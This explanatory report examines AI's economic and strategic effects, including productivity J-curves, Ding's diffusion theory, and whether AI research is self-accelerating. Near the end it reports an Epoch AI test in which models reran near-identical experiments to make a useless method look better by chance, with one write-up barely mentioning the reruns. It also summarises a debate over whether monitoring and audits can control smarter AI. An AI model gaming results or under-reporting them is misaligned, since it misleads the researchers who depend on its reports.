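In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang, Kroff and colleagues (2025) looked for a J-curve inside individual firms, using Census Bureau surveys from 2017 and 2021 that covered tens of thousands of American manufacturers. Adopting AI was associated with a short-run productivity loss of 1.33 percentage points. But firms that expect high returns are more likely to adopt early, which would hide some of the loss. Correcting for this statistically raised the estimated loss to about 60 percentage points.

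Those two estimates differ so widely that the study is much better evidence that early losses occur than of how large they are for a typical factory. Factories that used AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and employed fewer workers, which fits the idea of a costly reorganization.

Older factories lost the most. About a third of their losses came from abandoning structured management practices, such as tracking production targets. Firms with growth strategies lost less. Manufacturers that adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than the others, but this comparison covers only survivors, so it would miss any firms that AI had ruined. The surveys also predate ChatGPT, so they mostly cover AI for narrower industrial uses. Today's general models may be easier to install, though a factory would still have to fit them into its production line.

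### The figures in late 2026

American productivity has been growing faster, but it is hard to say how much AI has contributed. Syverson calculates that output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. If the faster rate continued for a decade, income per person would be about 7% higher than at the 2010s rate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, put growth over the year to the third quarter at 2.1%, the low end of the range for the past two years.

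AI probably didn't start the speedup, which began when spending on AI was still tiny relative to the economy. People were also changing jobs and starting companies at unusual rates during the pandemic, which may explain part of it. Syverson then compared sectors. Those that had adopted more AI by 2025 tended to have larger productivity gains, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance. Retail weakens it most, because its productivity rose sharply although few retailers used AI. Without retail the correlation more than doubles, but Syverson warns that there is little statistical justification for dropping a sector because it doesn't fit.

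Total output has been growing faster still. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026) attributes the latest upward revision to business investment in the AI build-out as well as consumer spending. This effect differs from the J-curve, because a new data center counts as output when it is built, even if no customer ever gets useful work out of it. National accounts can therefore show an AI boom well before AI makes other firms more productive.

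The J-curve is also consistent with almost any future productivity figure. Weak growth could mean that firms are still reorganizing, and strong growth could mean that the reorganization is working. Studies that follow particular workers or products are more informative, and software is the best field to study because AI does more there than in most professions.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, did double per developer. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, so the extra work was not obviously careless. However, developers may have met the company's target partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces. As the title suggests, faster writing also leaves people with more code to review.

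Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied whether the additional code reached users. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. With a 180% increase in coding activity, the amount of coding per release more than doubled, so either releases became much larger or much of the new code never reached users.

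These studies support the normal-technology view in one important respect. Even in an industry with cheap tools and few safety rules, a large gain in one task became a much smaller gain in finished products. But the 30% is a sizable increase, and it came within a few years. AI companies are also trying to automate the slow steps after coding, such as review and testing.

### From slow gains to no quick advantage

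To conclude from all this that no country can gain a quick decisive advantage, a critic needs four premises:

1. The delay affects a country's real capabilities as well as its statistics.
2. It also affects the uses of AI that could give a state power over its rivals, such as weapons development.
3. Rivals can obtain similar models and start reorganizing while the leader is still doing so.
4. The gains do not arrive so fast that a small difference in timing becomes decisive.

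The history of electrification is decent evidence for the first premise, despite disagreement about how long the delay lasted, but it supports the other three much less. Suppose two countries each need ten years to reorganize, and one gets the necessary AI six months before the other. The leader will start to benefit after ten years and its rival after ten and a half, so the lead is still six months. The delay helps the rival only if the rival uses the time to close the gap, perhaps by reorganizing around slightly worse models. That seems feasible, because staff training and better records are useful whichever model a firm buys.

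The later part of a J-curve is steep, which could favor the leader, but how much a lead is worth depends on the growth rate. American manufacturing productivity grew by roughly 5% a year in the 1920s, so a six-month lead at that pace would be worth about 2.5%. If output grew by 30% a year, closer to what Aschenbrenner expects once robots do the manufacturing, a six-month lead would be worth about 14% and a two-year lead about 69%. History is therefore evidence against a decisive advantage only if AI's gains arrive about as fast as earlier ones did. Syverson notes that earlier general-purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two. Some AI boosters claim 5 to 10 points, which no whole economy has experienced.

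A reader commenting on Syverson's article argues that electrification was more like a threshold than a curve. On this account, a factory gained almost nothing until its old power system wore out and its owner rebuilt the whole plant, and then gained a lot at once. If AI works like this, the first country past the threshold could briefly have a much larger advantage than it would under a smooth curve. But factories crossed the threshold at different times, which is why the boom of the 1920s lasted a decade even though it reached nearly every industry. A sudden national advantage would require many organizations to cross at about the same time, or one very important organization to cross.

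New firms may be able to skip much of the delay. A factory built in 1920 could have unit drive from the start, and the losses from industrial AI were concentrated among older manufacturers. A company founded today can likewise design its work around AI, which is a good reason to expect AI to spread faster than a study of existing firms would suggest. But new companies still have to find customers and raise money, and a start-up cannot easily replace a power grid or a shipyard. The effect of new firms on a whole country depends on how quickly they take business from older ones.

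AI may also do some of the reorganizing itself. It can train employees, turn scattered records into usable data and write the software that connects old systems. In the model, this makes intangible capital cheaper to build, so the dip becomes shallower and shorter. This is probably the best reason to doubt a delay of several decades, since electric motors could not help redesign the factories that used them.

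But only some of the necessary changes are of this kind. David says a major technology requires new forms of property, regulations and habits, among other things. AI can draft a regulation in minutes, but legislators still have to agree on it. The utilities of the 1910s needed political permission to build regional networks, however good their engineering was. A government that badly wanted to win a race might grant such permission quickly, so the delay depends partly on how urgent its leaders think the race is.

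Economic data could also miss a military advantage. The usual American productivity figures cover businesses and leave out the armed forces. National accounts generally value government services at what they cost, so a navy that became twice as effective on the same budget would show no increase in output. Flat productivity figures therefore don't rule out military gains from AI.

Armed forces also need complementary investment, as the Gulf War coalition did. AI-controlled drones would need factories, spare parts and commanders who know when to rely on them. These requirements probably rule out a sudden advantage in most conventional forces unless AI also speeds up manufacturing enormously. They are much weaker for the kind of hacking attack Aschenbrenner had in mind, so the history of factories is a poor guide to how long such an attack would take to prepare.

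## Why spreading a technology may matter more to national power than inventing it

Some countries may reorganize around a new technology faster than others. If the country that invents it takes ten years to reorganize, and a rival that gets it six months later takes eight, the rival finishes a year and a half earlier. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that the ability to spread new technologies decided which countries rose in past industrial revolutions. If Ding is right, the country with the best AI models could still fall behind one that uses slightly worse models more widely.

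### How the two theories differ

Ding criticizes leading-sector theory, the standard explanation in international relations for how new technology shifts the balance of power. According to this theory, a country rises by dominating innovation in one or two new, fast-growing industries and collecting the monopoly profits. The usual examples are cotton textiles in Britain and chemicals in Germany. People who frame AGI development as a race often reason the same way, treating AI laboratories as the leading sector and leaks of their secrets as a main danger.

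Ding thinks this theory looks for the effects of a general-purpose technology in the wrong place. In ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, a podcast interview by a Brussels research institute, he says that the AI industry matters little unless industries such as construction and education change their practices to use AI. He contrasts the theories on three points about how technology produces growth, which lead to a fourth about whom a country should train:

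| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the economy benefits | Almost at once | After decades |
| What gives a country its edge | Inventing or commercializing first | Spreading the technology through its whole economy faster than rivals |
| Where growth occurs | One or two new industries | Many industries |
| Whom to train | A few brilliant scientists and inventors | A large number of competent engineers |

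Ding asks how a technological revolution makes one country more productive than its rivals, in cases where technology played the main part. He doesn't claim that technology explains every country's rise or fall. He focuses on productivity because, in the history he draws on, states gained economic leadership first and later turned it into military and political influence.

Ding argues that one country spreads a technology faster than another because of its "skill infrastructure", the education and training systems that widen the pool of engineers able to apply the technology. These systems also standardize what engineers know, so a method that works in one industry can move to another. In the first industrial revolution, British mechanics got such training at evening lectures. Americans later built technical schools and public universities, and in the computer age they created degrees in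 computer science.

### Britain, the United States and Japan

Ding tests the two theories on three periods, beginning with Britain's rise from about 1780 to 1840. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a review of the book, British productivity and industrial output began to climb steeply only decades after inventions such as the spinning jenny, later than we would expect if new cotton inventions had driven the boom. Ding attributes the climb to the spread of iron machinery through many industries, and credits Britain's large supply of ordinary mechanics more than famous inventors such as James Watt.

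Some historians credit Britain's coal instead. Ding replies that the Netherlands also had cheap coal by the time iron machinery took off. This shows that coal was not enough, though it may still have been necessary. It is also hard to decide which technologies belong to which theory. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021), the doctoral thesis behind the book, lists iron and steam power as both candidate leading sectors and candidate general-purpose technologies for this period. The test therefore depends on showing that iron mattered through its use elsewhere in the economy.

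The leading-sector account of 1870 to 1914 focuses on Germany, which excelled in new science-based industries. But Germany never overtook Britain in total factor productivity, while the United States did. Ding attributes the American rise to the American system of manufacture, in which machine tools made parts so uniform that workers could assemble them without hand fitting. The system spread slowly from one industry to the next, and its timing fits the American rise better than the timing of electricity, whose large gains came after the First World War. He quotes the economist Arthur Lewis, who thought "Britain would have done well enough if she merely imitated German and American innovations."

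Ding considers two other explanations for American success: the army, whose armories pioneered interchangeable parts, and giant corporations. He accepts that firearms were an important testing ground, but finds that clockmakers did more to spread the methods, and that small arms contributed less than 0.3% of the value added by American industry between 1850 and 1940. As for giant corporations, mass producers accounted for only 10% to 20% of manufacturing's contribution to productivity growth, while firms that worked in batches or to order, including machine tool makers, produced a third of manufacturing value added from 1899 to 1909.

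Japan from 1960 to 2000 is the most damaging case for leading-sector theory. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and important parts of the semiconductor industry, and in a 1990 poll 58% of Americans considered Japan's economic power a greater threat to their security than the Soviet military. Japan's total factor productivity grew by 2.4% a year from 1983 to 1991. That rate fell to 0.2% in the 1990s, and by 2002 the gap between Japanese and American output per person was wider than in 1980. Meanwhile, the United States had adopted computers across more of its economy, helped by a larger pool of software engineers and computer scientists.

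Japan is weaker evidence for Ding's own theory. He acknowledges that the case offers only "muted" support, because a country can fail to overtake another for many reasons. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a review of the book in the journal *Asia Policy*, includes two such reasons from the political scientist David Kang. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, and its governments put off economic reform for decades. Ding replied that Japan had come close anyway, since its total output reached 71% of the American level in the early 1990s, whereas China's is now about 65%. He did not address the delay in reform, which could also help explain why Japanese firms were slow to make good use of computers.

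### Dyes and chemical engineering

The chemical industry shows how one country can lead in science while another gets more use out of it. In the late 19th century, Germany dominated the production and export of synthetic dyes, and ambitious American chemists went to German universities for their doctorates.

A chemist who discovers a dye knows how to make a little of it in a flask. A factory has to produce tons of it, through steps such as heating, filtering and crystallizing. American engineers recognized that chemical plants of all kinds combine the same few steps, which they called unit operations. Someone who had learned to crystallize one substance on a large scale could apply the principles to another, so the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other schools taught these steps as a separate discipline. Graduates could work in oil refining or food preservation as well as in dyes.

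Ding found that no university outside the United States had a chemical engineering department until the 1930s. German firms kept chemists and mechanical engineers strictly apart and had to teach engineering skills themselves. Because each firm trained its own people, methods stayed secret and companies learned little from one another.

Britain does not fit a simple version of this argument. Between the world wars it had more accredited chemical engineers relative to its population than the United States, yet it gained less. Ding attributes this to weak links between British universities and industry, and to Britain's slower acceptance of unit operations. That is plausible, but it also shows how flexible the idea of skill infrastructure is, because it allows an appeal to the quality of engineers' connections when their number would predict the wrong country.

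Chemical engineering produced its large economic benefits after the United States had already overtaken Britain, so it can't have caused that change, and Ding calls the comparison a secondary test. It is still good evidence that Germany's lead in dyes did not bring it the wider benefits of chemistry.

### China's diffusion deficit

Ding says a country has a "diffusion deficit" when it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. He argues that Western analysts overestimated the postwar Soviet Union because they looked mainly at its innovations. In his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) argued that many Americans were making the same mistake about China by counting patents, scientific papers and research spending.

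To measure the difference, he took the 2020 edition of the Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on many separate indicators. He classed some as signs of innovation capacity, such as the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. Others he classed as signs of diffusion capacity, such as the strength of links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world rankings within the two groups, where a lower number is better:

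| Average world ranking | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China ranked only about two places behind the United States in innovation but about 20 places behind in diffusion. The United States also did worse on diffusion than on innovation, but its gap was smaller.

Other figures in the testimony support the same conclusion:

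- China ranked 83rd on an international index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States.
- In 2018, more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate.
- In 2020 and 2021, the United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and China had 29.
- From 2015 to 2019, the United States produced more than twice as many AI papers written jointly by people in universities and companies.

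The cloud figure measures diffusion directly, but several of the others measure conditions that should help it. The university count is the most doubtful figure. Ding treats publishing at a leading conference as a minimum standard for training average AI engineers, but it is a sign of research ability. The count would exclude a college that trained thousands of competent programmers and published nothing.

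### Whether the deficit still exists

The newest of these figures date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and China's position has changed since then, most clearly in innovation. Ding told the Senate in 2023 that Chinese language models were years behind, not months, and that the American lead should last. In March 2026, the best American model scored 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464 on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which (The Next Web, 2026, reporting on Stanford University's AI Index). A gap of 39 points means that people prefer the stronger model about 56% of the time.

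Better Chinese models are consistent with a diffusion deficit, and would have widened it if adoption had stood still. But adoption has also grown quickly. The newsletter China Innovation Watch reports that 602 million people in China, or 42.8% of the population, used generative AI in the six months to December 2025, up 25 percentage points in a year. In the United States, 54.6% of working-age adults used it in November 2025, up about 10 points. The Chinese percentage includes children and retired people, so the true gap is probably smaller than these figures imply.

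In 2023, Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. By 2026, China led in robot installations, according to China Innovation Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. Because China has an enormous manufacturing workforce, its lead in total installations does not prove that a typical Chinese factory is more automated than an American one.

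It is much harder to compare how intensively ordinary firms use AI. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that surveys of adoption in the two countries conflict, depending on who was surveyed and what was counted. The Wire China, a business magazine, reports that leading Chinese models have fewer regular users than leading American ones. But several of the Chinese models are open-weight, and their developers' figures leave out companies that run their own copies. These copies could matter a great deal in industry. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models let Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers deploy AI cheaply. Announcements can also exaggerate adoption. Ding told ECIPE that some Chinese hospitals had advertised their use of the DeepSeek model purely for publicity.

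In that interview he still considered the United States very well placed, relying again on the count of 159 universities to 29. The newer evidence makes this less certain. China has probably narrowed the gap in consumer use and in robotics, and nobody has good enough data on intensive use by firms to say which country is ahead. Ding had also argued that leaders in both countries drew the wrong lesson from history by concentrating on breakthroughs. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told Congress in April that China's policymakers were aiming to put AI to use rather than to reach AGI (Chan 2026). He did not define AGI further when drawing this contrast.

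The theory does not depend on China being worse at spreading AI. If China turned out to be better at it, a small American lead in models would be worth even less, and Americans could take less comfort from the theory. In 2023 Ding could advise senators to "keep calm" because the United States led in both invention and diffusion. Both leads are less secure now.

### Objections to the theory

Three cases are not many, and only two of them ended with a new economic leader. Ding told ECIPE that he arrived at the diffusion explanation by studying this history, so the cases that test the theory are the same ones that suggested it. The book adds a statistical analysis of software engineering skills and computerization in a larger group of countries. This can test whether skills help a technology spread, but not whether spreading a technology makes a country the leading power, because very few countries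 have ever been in a position to become one.

A more serious difficulty is that the same country often leads in both invention and diffusion. In the *Asia Policy* reviews, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the possibility that countries with early monopolies are also more likely to spread a technology widely, though they think the Japanese case counts against it. Ding told the Senate that the two abilities can be highly correlated. A pioneer gets a head start on adoption, and foreigners may struggle to absorb an invention without the unwritten knowledge of the people who developed it. The German and Japanese cases therefore show that invention is not enough, but they don't show that it hardly matters.

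Ding's best reply is that knowledge spreads more easily between countries than within them. He cites an estimate that 93% of total factor productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. He also told ECIPE that research shows leading firms in different countries now adopt innovations at more similar times, while the gap between those firms and the rest of their own economies has grown. This reply holds for AI only if foreigners can get the technology. A government can cut off access to a model that runs only on its own country's servers, which it could not do with the principles of chemical engineering. Threatening to cut off access gives it less leverage when a rival's models are almost as good.

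Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, doubts that policymakers can use the theory, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose and few politicians plan for benefits that are decades away. Wei and Solingen add that Ding doesn't specify which training institutions work, so an observer can identify the good ones only after they have succeeded. Ding concedes this in his response to the reviews, but he points to methods for identifying likely general-purpose technologies early by counting how many kinds of patents mention them. He also thinks governments can at least use the theory to learn what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students, who enlarge the American pool of AI engineers.

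Ding told the Senate that his argument was about economic competition, meaning a state's ability to keep growing faster than its rivals. It has less bearing on prestige, control of supply chains and military power, and he accepted that giving priority to innovation may be right in those areas. But an army that fields a new system first may still be slow to adopt it throughout its ranks. Critics therefore cannot use his evidence on which economies grew faster over several decades to refute Aschenbrenner's argument for racing, which is about a sudden military advantage.

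AI may also differ from the technologies in Ding's cases. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and so would spread mainly by being copied. In Ding's theory, a shortage of trained engineers is one of the main obstacles to adoption. If AI can do much of their work, that shortage matters less, and a country's supply of capable models and computer chips matters more. Leading in invention would then help a country lead in diffusion too.

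AI that speeds up invention would pose a different challenge to the theory, because a country whose AI improves the next generation of AI might move further ahead while its rivals were still spreading the last one. Germany's lead in dyes did not make its chemists progressively faster at discovering new chemistry, so other countries had time to learn what the Germans knew. Ding expects AI to have a slower effect. He dates its start as a general-purpose technology to 2012, when a program called AlexNet showed the power of modern neural networks, and he told ECIPE that he did not expect a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts AI earliest. None of his three cases involved a technology that could do its own research, so they offer little evidence on whether he is right.

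## The reply from self-improving AI research

People who expect rapid gains think AI's growing ability to do its own research matters more than the history of earlier technologies. AI laboratories start using a new model as soon as it works, so models there could help build better models for many months before hospitals or factories changed much. Studies of how hospitals and factories adopt technology would then be a poor guide to how capable AI becomes, though they might still be a good guide to what happens afterwards.

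The AI Futures Project makes this case most fully in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The project expected AI to begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and called this its biggest disagreement with them.

### A loop inside the laboratory

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research to AI, and "recursive self-improvement" for the end point, at which no human needs to intervene. Nobody has reached that point, since people at the companies still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Many forecasters also use "recursive self-improvement" for a loop in which people still take part. Such a loop matters for the race because it could speed up research a lot even before that point.

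The AI Futures Project thinks three groups of adopters matter most: the AI laboratories, the government and the military. Laboratories face the lowest barriers to adoption because they are lightly regulated, their staff are unusually good at using AI, and they get each new model first. A hospital that tries a new model risks harming patients and being sued, while a laboratory that lets an AI agent run an experiment mostly risks wasting computing time, as long as the agent stays under control.

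The AI Futures Project's argument about data efficiency, or how much a system learns from each example, also applies to laboratories. People's data efficiency varies by orders of magnitude, so the project sees no reason why AI must stop at the human level. It expects AI's data efficiency to improve, like its other abilities, as AI gets more computing power, better algorithms and a larger role in its own development. This argument is more persuasive for AI research than for medicine because most AI experiments run entirely on computers, and a laboratory can repeat them as often as its chips allow without a regulator's permission.

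Narayanan and Kapoor also expect automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees, and its forecasts contain no jumps, but the curves become very steep. Its essay compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

The rest of the essay is about risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI with measures such as monitoring, audits and limits on what a system can access. The AI Futures Project accepts these for systems near the human level but doubts they would hold against much smarter ones, just as a good password protects someone from ordinary criminals but not from a determined intelligence service. It also objects that the two set aside catastrophic misalignment as "speculative", and compares them to commentators in early March 2020 who thought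 forecasts of a pandemic rested on too many unproven assumptions. It thinks preparation is worthwhile even if the danger is 25 or more years away. It still describes the two critics as "maybe 75% allies", since both sides want transparency rules, whistleblower protections and international cooperation.

### When research speeds itself up

Fast adoption inside laboratories isn't enough for the argument. Each improvement must also make the next one come sooner. Economists use a simple equation for research that shows when this happens:

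dA/dt = c × A^φ × R^λ

A is the level of the technology, here the quality of AI methods, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect later ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries serve as tools for later ones, and negative if the main effect is that the easy discoveries have already been made. The exponent λ (lambda) describes the return to extra effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work.

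When people do the research, R depends on how many of them a company can hire. When AI does it, R grows with A. If it grows in proportion to A, the equation becomes, with a new constant k:

dA/dt = k × A^(φ + λ)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1). If φ + λ is greater than 1, this rate rises as AI improves. If the sum is exactly 1, the rate stays constant, and below 1 it falls. Put differently, each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − φ − λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

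| φ + λ | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

In the last row, even an endless series of doublings would take only about 41 months in total, so A would become infinite. That can't happen, so something missing from the equation would have to stop it. But AI could go through several doublings in a year long before then.

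The condition is hard to check because A has no natural unit. Measuring A by benchmark scores may give a different φ than measuring it by the cost of training. Research effort is also only assumed to grow in proportion to A.

### Chips, experiments and the slowest step

AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. Suppose research effort depends equally on AI labor and the number of chips, so that R is the square root of their product. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the AI labor raises effort by only 41%. If φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, their sum is 1.2, so growth would accelerate if labor were all that mattered. With fixed chips, only half of λ counts, so the sum falls to 0.8 and growth slows.

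Better AI can loosen this limit by choosing more informative experiments, trying ideas on smaller models first, or finding training methods that need less compute, so that the same chips do more. How much this helps depends on whether these savings keep pace with the growing supply of AI labor.

Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, makes a more general point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI speeds up only part of a process, the rest limits the total speedup. Making half of a research project a hundred times faster makes the whole project about twice as fast. To make the whole project ten times faster, AI would have to speed up about 91% of it a hundredfold. The newsletter lists computing power and data from real-world experiments as possible bottlenecks, along with others that nobody has noticed because they aren't holding anything up yet.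 For example, few people saw how important power supply was until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers.

### How a six-month lead could grow

Despite those limits, some economic models predict that automating AI research would compress many years of progress into months, as *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes. If so, a short lead in the race could mean a large gap in progress.

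Suppose two laboratories improve at the same pace and one is six months ahead. The leader reaches a level at which AI takes over its research and makes it ten times faster. The follower keeps to the old pace until it reaches the same level, and then speeds up by the same amount. The table counts progress from that level, in years at the old pace:

| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader | Follower | Gap |
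|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −0.25 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The follower stays six months behind on the calendar, but the gap in capability grows tenfold, to the equivalent of five years of progress. That is a large gap, since ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026.

The gap stops growing after six months because both laboratories are then equally fast. It would keep growing if the leader's research kept accelerating, and it would be smaller if the follower copied or stole the leader's methods. Chips also limit the gap, because much past progress came from buying more of them every year, and AI research can't make chip factories deliver five years' worth in six months. If half of past progress came from better methods and half from more chips, a tenfold speedup in methods would make overall progress 5.5 times faster, and the gap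 after six months would be 2.75 years. If AI only doubled the pace of progress, the gap would be one year.

### How much faster AI has made research at Anthropic

There is good evidence that laboratories adopt their own AI quickly. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024 (Infobae, October 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

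The second estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and is hard to reconcile with an earlier one. According to The Decoder, Anthropic in June attributed only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions to people. Both figures can be right if most of those decisions are small and fall within projects that people lead.

OpenAI has similarly reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model, Luna. Post-training turns a raw language model into a usable product. OpenAI said Sol's help saved its researchers several weeks.

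METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the overall effect. METR, a research group that tests AI models, had extensive access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR concluded that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

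Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another possible explanation for faster progress is that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in 2024. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability began rising faster at about that time. But METR's comparison period already includes the first year or so of reasoning models, so these models don't easily explain a further doubling.

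If METR is right, engineers who produce 45 times as much code have made progress only about twice as fast. Amdahl's law would predict something like this. If writing code had once taken half the time in a research project and now took none, the project would go twice as fast and then stop getting faster. For the loop to continue, AI has to take over the other half as well, which includes deciding what to try and interpreting the results.

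### Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, members of the AI Futures Project brought their forecasts forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

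Lifland and colleagues estimated the date in several ways. Extrapolating the recent rise in AI's research taste (its skill at deciding what to investigate) gave July to September 2027. Extrapolating the share of research that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating what AI companies' staff say about their own productivity gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

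These dates are less independent than they look, because most of the methods draw on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. Before the update, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. They deserve credit for publishing it, but a model that was just so far off could be wrong again in either direction.

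Their conclusion is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's. They expect companies to build such a researcher before anyone knows how to align it, and think China could probably steal the method for training it. They therefore want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

### Research that a computer can check

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can make important discoveries. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but objected that the human work behind it had not received proper credit (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills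 Theory*). In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology (GeekRadar, December 2026, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*).

Another result is closer to AI research because it concerns algorithms. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two assumptions that theorists had relied on for years about how quickly computers can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. For one of the problems, however, the exponent in the running time fell only from 2 to 1.9992. With a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps before any overhead, so even a major discovery about computation may do nothing to speed up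 the next AI model.

These results refute the idea that AI can only recombine what people already know. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a program can check every step of a formal proof and no experiment has to run on thousands of chips. Programming has some of the same advantages. Clark (2026) reports in a newsletter on AI research that in a test called MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 of computing to finish a task that would take a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

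Parts of AI research, such as making a given model train faster, are just as easy to check. Agents run by the company Prime Intellect beat a human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model. But when Prime Intellect tested agents without internet access, none produced a fundamentally new method. They succeeded with techniques much like those already in the literature.

### Research that needs judgment

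Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and a strong existing method to beat. Neither AI had internet access or had seen the Self-Distillation Policy Optimization paper.

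Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from repeated runs, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments so that a useless method would look better by chance. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up barely mentioned them.

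Newer models, which had probably learned about the human method in training, did better but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. This suggests that AI has difficulty carrying out ideas as well as having them.

The test favors the critics because Epoch AI picked a paper that had succeeded, and most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have found anything as good either. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same task. Owen and Bye also note that recent models do far better than those of a year ago would have.

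In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions with no score to maximize. These were the main questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when the data a model receives has changed. The agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use and additional credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agent's results as if for the conference.

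They scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashed machines, which most of the study's collaborators had not expected. The agents also proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own, but they dropped good ideas after small, badly designed tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both spent less than half of their budget for model use. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats and kept the same research design.

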